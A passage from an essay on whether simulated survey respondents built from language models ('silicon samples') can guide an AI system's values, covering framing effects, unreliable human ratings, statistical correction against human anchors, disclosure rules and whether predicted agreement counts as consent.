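The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had gone further in a 1972 lecture, published as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (Bourdieu, 1973). He disputes three assumptions that he says every poll makes: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions count equally, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. On the third, he found that French polling institutes had asked the public more than 200 questions about education since the unrest of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. They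 often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, an issue that worried the government, but very rarely asked whether teaching should change. On this view, even a perfectly worded question can mislead, because the people who commission polls have already decided what the public is to have an opinion about.

Bourdieu also shows how pollsters manufacture agreement by discarding people who don't answer. If 20% favour a government, 50% oppose it and 30% give no answer, leaving out the last group turns 50% opposition into 71%. In Bourdieu's view, politicians use the resulting percentage to justify a policy, claiming that public opinion is on their side where they once claimed that God was. Bourdieu was essentially making the charge of laundering against polls of real people, half a century before anyone made it against silicon samples.

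Several findings count against the strongest reading of this evidence. Druckman (2001) questions whether framing effects show that citizens are incompetent. That conclusion rests on the conjectures that frames supply arbitrary information and that elites use them to manipulate people. People usually hear more than one side in politics, and *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* reports experiments on urban growth and an extremist rally in which a frame's effect depended heavily on its quality. Zaller later acknowledged that the model in his 1992 book on mass opinion had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape. The gaps in the survey results also vary widely, from one point over an admitted communist's speech to about 40 points over welfare.

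So public opinion seems firmer on some questions than on others, and "does not exist" is an exaggeration. Bourdieu's closing definition is narrower than his title, since he says only that public opinion doesn't exist in the form pollsters assume. Opinion about the values of AI systems is likely to be among the least firm, because few people have had reason to form a settled view of them.

### The same weakness in feedback for AI training

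A developer who rejects silicon samples may keep using RLHF, in which people rate or compare an assistant's answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these ratings have the same weaknesses as survey answers. People rate things they have no opinion about, or make up a judgement on the spot. They may also agree on a word such as "helpful" while meaning different things by it. One participant in PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations, rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to see what value those scores could express.

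Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent, and between 90 and 100 people had rated both versions in each pair. About one rating in six changed by more than 30 points between versions. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

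The averages moved much less than the individual ratings. On two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average only rose from 48.2 to 49.3 because the changes went in both directions. The average for a pair of harmless questions about bank executives didn't move at all. On the reactor requests, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Only the reactor case resembles the forbid/allow experiment, since a designer who wants a particular result needs a wording that pushes most people the same way. Whether the two reactor requests are equivalent is also debatable. One is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, and a reasonable person might find the first more worrying.

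Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small wording test of their own, which gives the most dramatic figure. Participants rated two pairs of equivalent requests, and the average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings. But the test had only 15 participants, and the shift was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs. The study also reports that only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair, which is hard to reconcile with the average. Even if the other 13 had all moved five points in the same direction, those two would have had to move across the entire scale to produce it. The test is a reason to run a proper experiment, but the larger dataset is better evidence.

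Whose ratings are kept matters too. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A developer could defend either keeping or removing them, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. So a data-cleaning rule that few outsiders would see as a decision about values can change what the assistant learns to treat as harmful.

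This supports the parity reply, because the human surveys that silicon samples might replace are not a neutral baseline. It also means that the two kinds of distortion are not fully separate. A reward model can learn its raters' sensitivity to wording along with their values, and the assistant trained with it may later be used to simulate survey respondents.

### What the parity reply proves

Defenders of silicon samples can argue that human survey results vary with wording just as simulated ones do, and that on many questions no single wording is clearly the right one. A designer can therefore steer either kind of survey. On this argument, framing gives people who accept human surveys as a guide to an AI system's values no reason to reject silicon samples.

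The premises are largely true, and they refute any critic who treats a survey of real people as a neutral measure of what the public wants. A developer who asked 1,000 real people only the "forbid" version of the company's question and announced the result as the public's verdict would be open to much the same charge as one who asked 1,000 personas.

The conclusion needs a further premise, though. "Both depend on framing" doesn't imply "both depend on framing equally", just as two clocks can both be wrong when one is out by a minute and the other by an hour. Take all the wordings that a fair-minded reader would accept. Let R_H be the gap between the highest and lowest results that these would produce among real people. Let R_S be the gap for a silicon sample, across the same wordings and every reasonable configuration. Human experiments show that R_H is greater than zero and sometimes very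 large. For simulation to be no worse, the defender needs

R_S ≤ R_H

and no experiment on people alone can establish that. In the company's example, R_H for the two wordings was 5 points, and R_S is already at least 9 before anyone changes the model or the personas. With other numbers R_S could be the smaller of the two. A fair comparison would also add the pollster's own choices to the human side, since decisions about weighting moved the results of Nate Cohn's five pollsters by up to five points.

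A simulation can distort survey results even if the deeper claim is right and no opinion exists apart from the question. The error e(w,c) compares the simulated result with what people would answer to the *same* question, so a defender can't use that claim to argue that there is nothing to distort. Bartels may be right that neither wording, "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", reveals what Americans really wanted. But no more than a quarter of them said the country spent too little on welfare, so a simulation that put the figure at 45% would be wrong.

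The two distortions can differ in how easily outsiders can see them, as well as in size. Readers who see the question in a human poll can often guess which way it leans, because they react to the same words as the respondents. Both sides in Houston knew how the wording would help or hurt them. Few people could guess from a model's name and a persona template whether the combination adds five points or subtracts them. Human polls lose this advantage if nobody publishes the question, and Bourdieu was already complaining that journalists simplify results until only a percentage is left.

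The two distortions also call for different corrections. For a human framing effect, the standard tool is Rugg's random split, which CBS News and the New York Times routinely built into their polls. It shows how much the wording matters but not which answer is right, so the honest course is to report both results. A designer can run the same split on personas at almost no cost, but the difference between the results may combine a real human framing effect with the simulation's own error. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* that models can change their answers in response to spelling mistakes that don't affect people's answers.

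Defenders can use this last point in their favor. A simulation's error can be defined as its distance from the answer people would give to the same question, whereas Bartels sees no way to say which human answer is the true one. In principle, then, a designer can correct a simulation's error more fully than a pollster can correct a framing effect. But the correction requires answers from real people, so a designer without them can't claim this advantage.

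### Whether respondents can refuse the question

Critics can also repeat their argument that personas don't push back, which doesn't depend on the size of any error. Real people can refuse a question, complain about its wording or organise against the result. After the Houston vote, opponents of affirmative action argued in court that the council's wording was illegal, which no persona will ever do.

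Defenders can answer that a fixed questionnaire rarely gives people much chance to object. Someone else chooses the subject, wording and possible answers, and Bourdieu thought one of the worst effects of polls was making people answer questions they had never considered. Rating tasks for AI training can be just as restrictive. The participant who scored a greeting three times had to give it some number. Even when people decline to answer, the researcher may drop them from the total, as in the 54% figure for Rugg's experiment. Drawing on Schuman and Presser's work, Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) recommends starting with open questions and, for researchers who want informed opinion, offering a "don't know" option, but designers are free to ignore this advice.

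Much of this reply is right, but it understates what researchers can learn from refusals. Bourdieu found that women declined to answer more often than men, and that the difference grew as questions became more political. Less educated people declined more often on questions that required knowledge. These patterns helped him work out what people thought a question was about and whom it left out. They were evidence because actual people had declined to answer, whereas a persona's "don't know" shows only what the model predicts.

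People can also act outside the questionnaire, by leaving the panel, talking to a journalist or going to court. Whether that freedom turns their answers into consent is a separate question. Some people also have more of it than others. Bourdieu thought that the opinions that sway ministers belong mostly to influential people, and someone who has never heard of a consultation on AI values cannot protest about its wording.

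The rejoinder therefore gives only modest support to a closed, multiple-choice poll. It gives much stronger support to consultations such as the one CIP and Anthropic ran, where participants could write their own statements and so change what others voted on.

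## The case for simulation as a check on wording, with human data as an anchor

A designer can accept most of both sides' arguments so far and still find a use for silicon samples. If human answers depend on wording, a company should find out how much before it asks the public anything, and simulation is a cheap way to do that. On this view, the designer uses personas to help test the questions but gets the answers from people, and corrects any simulated figure against human data before relying on it.

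### Trying many wordings before asking people

Suppose the company collects 200 versions of its question about withholding dangerous information. Testing each version on 500 different people would take 100,000 respondents, whereas running all of them past 1,000 personas needs only computing time. If simulated support ranges from 44% to 63%, the range includes the company's 50% threshold, so whoever picks the wording may decide the outcome. The company can then test versions from both ends of the range on real people in a random split like Rugg's. If all 200 versions land between 58% and 62%, the majority doesn't depend on one author's phrasing.

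Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this order of work "simulate-then-validate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Researchers use simulation to help decide which studies are worth running, and human participants provide the evidence. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). They rate simulated respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially as a full replacement for people, but see much less danger in clearly labelled pretesting. They also note that a model's sensitivity to its prompt becomes useful when the aim is to produce alternative framings.

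*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster preparedness, used seven language-model methods to predict 16 answers for each of 189 people from their demographic profiles alone. The predictions could inform the questionnaire and the analysis plan, but they never entered the final data.

The strength of the argument from many wordings depends on which wordings are tested. Two hundred paraphrases by one author or one model may all rest on the same assumption, such as that withholding information makes an assistant safe. The company would do better to have opponents of the rule write half of them.

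A model's answers may also stay the same when a change in wording would change people's answers, as in the earlier example where the gap between "allow" and "forbid" nearly disappeared in simulation. Simulated agreement across wordings is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary human test, whereas a company that is falsely reassured won't run one. A careful company would test at least one pair of wordings on people even when every simulated result agrees.

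### Publishing the attempts and fixing them in advance

Cheap trials are just as useful to a designer who wants a particular answer. Suppose simulated support is equally likely to fall above or below 50% in each of five configurations, independently. The chance that at least one shows a majority is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. A designer who runs all five and publishes one can therefore nearly always publish a majority. A reader who saw all five would realise that the result was due to chance, so the first safeguard is to publish every wording and configuration tried.

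Professional rules now go part of the way. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, AI-generated responses are not "participants", and researchers must identify them as AI-generated. Researchers should not call such data a poll or a survey. When they release results they must disclose:

- the exact wording behind the results they report, with any instructions to chatbots;
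- how they generated the AI responses;
- how many human responses they collected;
- whether and how anyone validated the AI's output, or that this is unknown.

A description of a mixed sample must say that some participants were not human. AAPOR also expects researchers to try in good faith to correct clients and sponsors who distort their data. Heartland Forward published its maternal health results before the amendment, but its use of the word "poll" and its omission of the question wording would both breach the new code.

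Rothschild and colleagues add a longer list of disclosures that they encourage but don't require, including the model's version, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. They do, however, urge journals to require them. Their example statement for a simulated study says that synthetic responses cannot yield a margin of error. They also advise against reporting how many AI instances took part, since the number is a poor indicator of quality, but the example statement begins by reporting 500 synthetic responses.

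These rules have gaps where the charge of laundering is strongest. The code's wording requirement covers only the questions "from which results are reported", so a designer who tries 200 versions and reports results from one has to disclose only that version. Researchers also have to disclose only when they release results to the public or a client. A developer that simulates opinion privately and trains an assistant on the outcome may never release any results, and so may never have to disclose anything.

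Pre-registration is meant to close the first part of this gap by preventing the designer from picking a favourite after seeing the results. Before the first run, the designer files the wordings, the configuration and a rule for reading the results, such as adopting the proposal only if support exceeds 50% under all ten listed wordings. This is weaker protection than in a human study, because a designer can secretly rehearse a simulation many times, find a favourable set of choices and then register those, which would be hard to do with a survey of 1,000 people. A stronger plan commits the designer to something that can't be rehearsed, such as a comparison with human answers that nobody has collected yet.

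### Checks on the simulated answers themselves

Designers can find some faults in a simulation with few or no human answers. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks for them to run before they pay for a large survey. Passing doesn't prove a simulation accurate, but failing is a reason to change the method or abandon it. The paper's test case is content moderation, where simulated men and women rate how much a claim could harm particular groups.

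The first check is logical consistency. The tester asks the model to answer as men, as women, and then from a "neutral" or average point of view. If simulated men rate a claim at 3 and simulated women at 5, the average must be between 3 and 5. A rating of 5.5 means at least one of the three figures is wrong. In a 2025 preprint, Neumann and colleagues report that only 20% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed. In the others, the "neutral" answer was more extreme than either group's. Some failures may come from the word "neutral", which can also mean impartial. The team tried four prompts because there was no established way to ask for an average.

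The second check is agreement with stakeholder expectations, meaning what people who know the field already have good reason to believe. Men and women should not differ over whether a circle is round, but earlier research suggests that they do differ over how harmful claims about abortion are. In the preprint, three versions of GPT-3.5 and Amazon's Titan produced a gender gap on obvious statements like the one about the circle. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral did not, but they also showed no significant gap on abortion, so no model met both expectations. The published study covers nine models, plus variants that the team fine-tuned or gave worked examples, and none passed in full. The models named in the preprint are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but anyone can repeat the checks.

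As a third check in the preprint, Neumann and colleagues tested stability across model updates by giving the same prompts to versions of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. Simulated men's harm ratings for claims about Black Americans shifted by about two points on the rating scale between the first version and the last, and even the ratings of harmless, obvious statements changed. Registering a prompt therefore doesn't fix the configuration unless the designer also fixes the model version.

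The expectations check is harder to apply to AI values. Decades of surveys provide independent expectations about abortion, but far less is known about which groups disagree over an assistant's refusals. If designers use their own expectations instead, a simulation passes by agreeing with them, which is close to what Weatherby and Recht feared. Neumann and colleagues also warn that optimising a model to pass the consistency check would undermine the check, and a designer who keeps rewriting personas until they pass undermines it in the same way.

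### Comparing simulated answers with human ones

Hullman and colleagues use the term "validate-then-simulate" for comparing a simulation with people on some questions and, if the match is close, trusting it on others. They argue that even a very close match cannot guarantee that the simulation will be right on the other questions. One reason is that the model may have seen the test questions during training, in which case its success on them is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. In a review they cite, only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios.

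Another reason is that small errors can correlate with what the researcher is studying. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was biased by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A simulation could mislead the company about the difference between wordings if it were accurate on average but a few points too high whenever the question mentions safety.

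A simulation can also be accurate for a whole population but wrong about groups within it. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) proposes a test called structural consistency, which requires simulated proportions to be right for broad groups and for every finer subgroup. For example, a simulation might be right about men overall but wrong in opposite directions about young men and old men. The test is demanding because it needs human data for each subgroup.

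Hullman and colleagues describe a sounder design from recent work on simulated experiments. The researcher lists every scenario of interest, then draws some at random to test on people. The researcher uses one part of that sample to choose the best prompts and the other to measure accuracy. Because the tested scenarios were drawn at random, the measured accuracy holds for the whole list, within a calculable margin, even if the model has memorised some of it.

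The same design would work for wordings. The company could draw 40 of its 200 versions at random, put each to 100 people, tune the simulation on 20 and test it on the other 20. It could then estimate how far to trust the simulation on the 160 versions that nobody had answered. This would take 4,000 respondents, far fewer than 100,000, but the company would still need to survey the public.

### Correcting the simulated result

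Where the designer has human answers to the very question at issue, statistics offers something better than a verdict of "close enough". The method is called prediction-powered inference, and it needs a *human anchor*, a smaller set of real answers to the same question. The designer also simulates each person in the anchor from that person's background, so that every human answer has a simulated counterpart. Then, as Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, set out:

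corrected result = simulated mean + average of (human answer − simulated answer) over the human anchor

Suppose the company asks whether its assistant should "protect the public by withholding" dangerous information, and 59% of a large silicon sample says yes. It then asks 500 randomly chosen people the same question, and 49% say yes, compared with 60% of their simulated counterparts. The average difference between the human and simulated answers is 49 − 60 = −11 points, so the corrected result is 59 − 11 = 48%, which is no longer a majority.

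The anchor gives an estimated error e(w,c) of +11 points. Subtracting that from the silicon sample's result gives an estimate of 48% for H(w), what the public would answer to this question. This is one point below the 49% that the 500 people gave, because their counterparts were one point more favourable than the silicon sample as a whole. That difference suggests that the 500 lean slightly further towards the rule than the public does.

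The correction also removes most of the advantage a designer could get from switching configurations. Suppose another model gives 45% for the whole silicon sample and 46% for the counterparts of the 500. The correction is then 49 − 46 = +3, and the result is again 48%. In practice the corrected figures would differ a little by chance, so a designer could still gain something by trying 20 configurations and keeping the most convenient figure.

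The method requires that the anchor and the silicon sample represent the same population and that the model has not learned from the anchor's answers. A designer who uses those answers to improve the prompt therefore needs new human answers for the correction.

Removing the error on average doesn't make the result precise. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the method with 100 human answers to each of three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulated averages missed the true ones by 35% to 86%, depending on how the team simulated the answers. The plain correction above cut this to between 7% and 19%. But it was less precise than using the 100 human answers alone, as if the researchers had thrown away a third or more of them.

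This happens when simulated answers predict individuals' answers so poorly that the differences between simulated and human answers vary more than the human answers do. With percentages like the company's, and personas that each answer yes or no, the plain correction improves on the human answers alone only if simulated and human answers correlate at about 0.5 or higher, and adding personas doesn't lower that threshold.

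The remedy is to multiply every simulated answer by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human answers. With λ at 0.3, the company's result would be 0.3 × 59 + (49 − 0.3 × 60) = 48.7%. In the tests by Krsteski and colleagues, tuning λ reduced the average error to between 3% and 5% and made the result slightly more precise than the human answers alone. Effective sample size, the number of people an all-human survey would need for the same precision, rose by 1% to 7% on average and by 14% in the best case.

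So 100 people plus a simulation were worth roughly 101 to 107 people. Other tests also found small gains. Wei and Zhu applied the correction to 83 opinion and health measures from two large American surveys, and language models added about 3% when estimating averages, while conventional statistical models trained on human survey answers added 7% to 12%. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which 100,000 simulated decisions raised the effective sample from 10,000 people to at most 11,275. They ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to correct a simulation might be just as happy with those answers alone. For a single question with one fixed wording, the human answers will often be enough.

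The case for including the simulation is stronger when a question is new, as most questions about AI values are, because language models don't need earlier answers to learn from as conventional models do. When Wei and Zhu had GPT-5-mini predict how people rated their own health, it did about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 answers. However, they found health generally easier to predict than opinion. Better language models should make simulation more useful, but only up to a point. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever comes to mind at the time, part of each answer is unpredictable by any method.

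### The framing effect that remains

The company's question described the rule as protecting the public. An opponent might instead ask whether the assistant should "refuse to answer adults' questions" about dangerous subjects. Suppose 41% of people say yes to that version. If the company simulates it and corrects the result with a second anchor, it should get about 41%. The two corrected results then differ by 48 − 41 = 7 points, which is the human framing effect.

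A larger anchor would not close this gap. Even if the company surveyed every adult in the country, leaving no simulation error, the results would still be 48% for one version and 41% for the other, because the correction removes e but leaves H(w), which includes the effect of the frame.

The company also can't save money by reusing the first correction. If the silicon sample gave 46% for the opponent's version, subtracting the same 11 points would produce 35%, but people gave 41%. The error for that version is only 5 points, which the company can learn only by asking people that version too.

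The corrected figure also inherits the other faults of the human survey used to correct it. Wei and Zhu point out that the method does not by itself fix bias from people who never answered or could not be reached. If people who distrust AI companies tend to decline the survey, the correction pulls the simulation towards the views of those who took part.

Correcting the simulation could even make the framing harder to notice. A company that reports only the 48% can truthfully say it checked its simulation against 500 people, and most readers would take this as reassurance about the whole result. Here the rule falls short of 50% under both descriptions, but with a 45% threshold the wording would again have decided the outcome, even though the statistics were sound. The company could require the rule to pass under both descriptions, but it would have to commit to this before seeing any results,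 and someone would still have to choose the descriptions.

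## The view that predicted agreement is not consent, however accurate

Suppose the company's simulated personas gave exactly the percentages that a survey of the whole population would give, under any wording. The charge of compounding would then fail, and so would the charge of concealment if the company clearly labeled the results. Some critics would still object that a correct prediction of what people would agree to is not their agreement, and that no improvement in the model can make it so.

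The distinction is familiar from private life. A man who borrows his neighbour's car without asking may be right that she would have said yes, and she may not mind. But she had no chance to refuse, and if she complains, he can't reply that she agreed.

### What consent requires

On most accounts, consent is something a person does, such as signing a form or saying yes, and it permits others to do what would otherwise wrong that person. It counts only if the person knows roughly what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. They can usually withdraw it, at least until someone has acted on it. Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) traces the importance of consent to autonomy, or control over one's own life, but adds that consent is often suspect even when people actually give it.

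Philosophers dispute some of these conditions. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, rejects the common view that patients who decide in ignorance decide less autonomously. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a University of Oxford talk, presents studies in which ordinary people treated consent as valid as long as the person was capable of deciding, even if the decision wasn't rational. Both concern how well someone has to decide, but nobody in a silicon sample has decided anything. The people whom the personas resemble have never heard the question, so they can't refuse it or withdraw an answer they don't know about. The same is true of a digital twin, even though a real person supplied the data.

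*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) distinguishes hypothetical consent from tacit consent and from consent to something that may never happen. People consent tacitly when their conduct, such as accepting a benefit, shows in context that they accept the arrangement behind it. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage consents now to something that may never happen. In both cases, a person has actually consented. Hypothetical consent is only a claim about what someone would agree to if the occasion arose, and a silicon sample can provide only this kind of claim.

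### Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of John Rawls. Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they temporarily knew nothing of their talents, tastes or ambitions, a situation he called the original position. Dworkin doubts that this imaginary choice gives anyone a reason to accept the principles. He calls a hypothetical contract "no contract at all", whereas a real contract is a reason to enforce its terms even against someone who misjudged their interests when signing it.

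In Dworkin's main example, poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. The first player might say, "You would have agreed to abandon the hand in a case like this if we had discussed it beforehand." Dworkin thinks this is just a way of saying that the rule is fair. If the winning player can show that the rule is unfair, the imaginary agreement adds nothing. And if that player would have agreed only out of eagerness to start the game, they can say they were lucky that nobody asked.

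What people would agree to can also change over time. The owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should force a sale at $100 on Wednesday on the ground that the owner would have accepted on Monday. Similarly, someone who would have approved the company's rule on dangerous information last month may no longer approve of it after seeing the assistant turn away a worried parent asking about poisons.

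Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has good reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one. Dworkin explains that the man's will already inclined towards the decision when the doctor made it, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

A defender of silicon samples could argue that an accurate simulation is more like the doctor's guess than like Rawls's original position, because it predicts what people think now, in their actual circumstances. But the comparison with the doctor fails for two reasons. First, unlike the doctor's patient, the public can be asked, and a surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking does wrong even if the patient would have said yes. Second, the simulation predicts only a percentage, so if it correctly finds that 56% of people support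 the rule, up to 44% don't, and those people were not inclined towards the decision at all. The doctor's reasoning suits people who can't be asked, such as the future generations for whom Seth Baum recommends a proxy.

### What hypothetical agreement can still justify

Contractualists judge moral or political principles by whether suitable people would agree to them. Stark defends this approach against Dworkin by pointing out that most moral duties never depended on consent. For example, people have a duty not to harm others whether or not they have agreed to it. Asking what everyone would accept can therefore help show which principles are justified, even though hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone as a promise does. Stark extends this defence to political principles, but only on a particular view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' duty to obey.

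This answer defends hypothetical agreement as a method of justification, but the defence doesn't extend to silicon samples, because contractualists appeal to the agreement of idealised people. Some, such as Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, build moral requirements into the description of the people choosing or their circumstances. Others, such as Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier, assume only that the people are rational and suitably informed. Stark explains that the purpose in both cases is to remove irrelevant influences on the choice.

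An accurate silicon sample keeps those influences. In the company's example, real people support the rule less under "allow" than under "forbid", so a perfect simulation would show the same gap. Idealised people would presumably see that the two questions have the same practical consequence and answer them alike. Making a simulation more faithful to the public therefore moves it further from the agreement that contractualists have in mind.

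The designer could instead tell the personas to be informed and impartial. But no survey reaches idealised people, so there would be no human answers to check the result against, and the designer would have decided what counts as impartial. The output might contain good arguments, but the percentage in favour would mean very little.

Enoch (2017) defends hypothetical consent more directly, arguing in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that it can make a moral difference. Enoch distinguishes two concerns within autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation, which is living in keeping with one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent seems to bear mainly on nonalienation. An assistant whose rules match what its users care about is less alien to them than one with rules they would reject. An accurate simulation could help a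 developer build such an assistant, but the developer would still have the final say.

### Objections from democratic theory

Public decisions raise a further difficulty, because democracies bind people who voted against the result. If every rule needed everybody's consent, almost no law would be legitimate. Democratic theorists therefore look for a standard that a collective can meet, usually that each person has a fair share in making the decision. *Between Facts and Norms*, a Boston Review essay on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, describes one side of political freedom as "authoring the laws you live by". It also mentions that Habermas, like Dworkin, complained about Rawls's reliance on hypothetical deliberations.

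In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) apply this tradition to language models. They name six values that democratic procedures serve. The procedures affirm people's equal standing, authorise those who exercise power, and let citizens take part in political life. They also give losers a reason to accept defeat, change people's minds through contact with others, and pool what people know. Lazar and Manuali then consider models that represent individual voters by predicting their judgements. They think such models are not yet accurate enough, but ask what would follow if they were. They grant that an AI representative might follow a voter's preferences more faithfully than most politicians do, and that the experiment is worth running.

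Lazar and Manuali's objections are not all equally strong if we assume the predictions are accurate. They argue that people on the losing side have little reason to accept the verdict of a system nobody can inspect, whereas anyone can understand how a majority vote works. This objection would be weaker if the losers had proof that a real vote would have gone the same way. Lazar and Manuali also object that predictions from an initial survey treat preferences as fixed, but they note that a designer could ask people again.

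Other losses would remain however accurate the predictions became. Citizens don't develop political skills by leaving politics to an agent, and they don't come to see an opponent's point of view if they never meet one. A speaker on SayIt, a transcript archive, compares delegating deliberation to digital twins with sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The comparison is a good argument against replacing a citizens' assembly, but a weaker one against replacing a ten-minute multiple-choice survey, which gives respondents very little practice in deliberation.

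Critics of silicon samples also have to address a concession by Lazar and Manuali, who say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses coercion than when someone sets conversational norms for a chatbot. They see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. Their view seems right for an assistant's tone but less convincing for a rule on dangerous information, because such a rule also affects people who have never used the assistant and might be hurt by someone who has.

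Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose a different use for simulation in *A replica for our democracies?*. They suggest using digital twins, here meaning computer models of a whole deliberating group, to test the rules of a citizens' assembly before anyone convenes it. A simulation might show that random selection produces a less varied group than expected because some people tend to drop out. It might also suggest whether several rounds of discussion reduce polarisation more than a single round. The designer would first check the model by having it reproduce a past event, such as last year's vote on a city budget, and comparing the result with what happened. Real people would then deliberate under the rules that did best in simulation.

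Novelli and colleagues say they don't want to replace real deliberators. To avoid surveillance, they recommend "noisy" twins with statistically typical traits over close copies of individuals. They also call for open data and procedures to prevent hidden manipulation. Openness matters because simulation would help the clever manipulator Seth Baum describes.

A related paper, *Fake Plastic Voters*, offers political parties a way to decide when simulated focus groups are good enough, based on the purpose of the exercise, the risk of acting on the results, and the amount of real data behind the simulation. In an interview with Karpas (2026) for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli explained that a party shouldn't use simulated voters to learn how people make sense of politics. It might use them for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. By this standard,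 the company could use personas to look for confusing phrases in its proposed rule, but shouldn't adopt the rule on the basis of their approval.

### Polls of real people are not consent either

Defenders of simulation have a strong reply, which is that surveying real people wouldn't obtain the public's consent either. If the company surveyed 1,000 American adults, it would leave out well over 99.9% of the adult population, and nobody would have elected the respondents to speak for the rest. The respondents themselves would have agreed only to answer questions, not to the rule. Someone who says that a company should allow its assistant to withhold information has given an opinion about what the company ought to do, and hasn't given up the right to complain when the assistant withholds something from them.

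Even the consultation that CIP and Anthropic ran falls short of consent. Its participants knew what they were helping to write, so they came closer to authorising something than ordinary survey respondents do. But Anthropic kept control of the result, and nobody outside the sample had a vote. Anyone who rejects silicon samples as a basis for an AI system's values because they lack consent has the same reason to reject opinion polls.

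A poll of real people adds testimony. When a woman tells an interviewer that she opposes the rule, she vouches for the answer, and the interviewer can ask what she means or why she thinks so. A persona can also produce a reason, but no person vouches for it. If the simulation were perfect, her testimony would not change the percentage. But the company could know that its simulation was accurate only by comparing it with what people like her had said, so its confidence would still depend on testimony, even if it no longer collected much.

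Real respondents can also hold the company to account by contradicting a false report of what they said. This protection is weak in an anonymous survey, where each person knows only their own answer, but stronger in a consultation with named participants or a public record.

Real people can also surprise the researcher. Novelli told Karpas that language models imitate average behaviour well but imitate outliers poorly, and outliers matter in politics because they shift other people's opinions. This is partly a complaint about accuracy, since a perfect simulation would include the outliers. But even a perfect simulation of today's opinions can't include a view that nobody has formed yet, and people sometimes form their views when they are asked. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, raises a related concern in the same interview. If leaders use AI to learn what the public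 thinks and then reflect it back to the public, the simulated opinion may help to create the real one, and later surveys would then seem to confirm the prediction.

Human answers are better evidence than simulated ones because they are testimony and can be surprising, and accountability makes them harder to misuse, but none of these three features amounts to consent. Critics are right that predicted agreement isn't consent. Poll answers aren't consent either, so this objection applies specifically to simulated surveys only when someone presents the simulation as if people had taken part.

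### Agents that people set up and correct

An agent that a real person appoints falls between a persona that nobody authorised and a person who answers for themselves. The digital representatives of Jarrett and colleagues resemble such agents because they stand in for members of a discussion group. All 2,290 people behind the data gave informed consent to the research, but none of them appointed a representative to speak on their behalf.

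The models replaced people at only one step, criticizing the draft consensus statement. In one example, a participant supported a compulsory wealth tax but worried that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. After training on other participants' criticisms, the larger of two models wrote much the same thing. The smaller one merely agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

Jarrett and colleagues then compared the final consensus statements, using another model to estimate how strongly each participant would endorse them. Statements based on criticisms from untrained representatives scored significantly worse than those based on participants' real criticisms. Using trained representatives lowered the scores little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone in the group. But no participant judged the representatives or the resulting statements, and Jarrett and colleagues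 acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest test of whether a representative is faithful.

Jarrett and colleagues' definition of a good representative, one that leads to an equally good outcome, also has a weakness. In a second test, an AI judge found only small differences between the representatives when a single participant was replaced, probably because the mediator tended to disregard outlying criticisms. A representative that dropped its owner's unusual objection could therefore still pass. Someone in a small minority might reasonably want a representative to raise the objection even if it doesn't change the outcome. The researchers built the system for simulation and say it should not replace human accountability in decisions.

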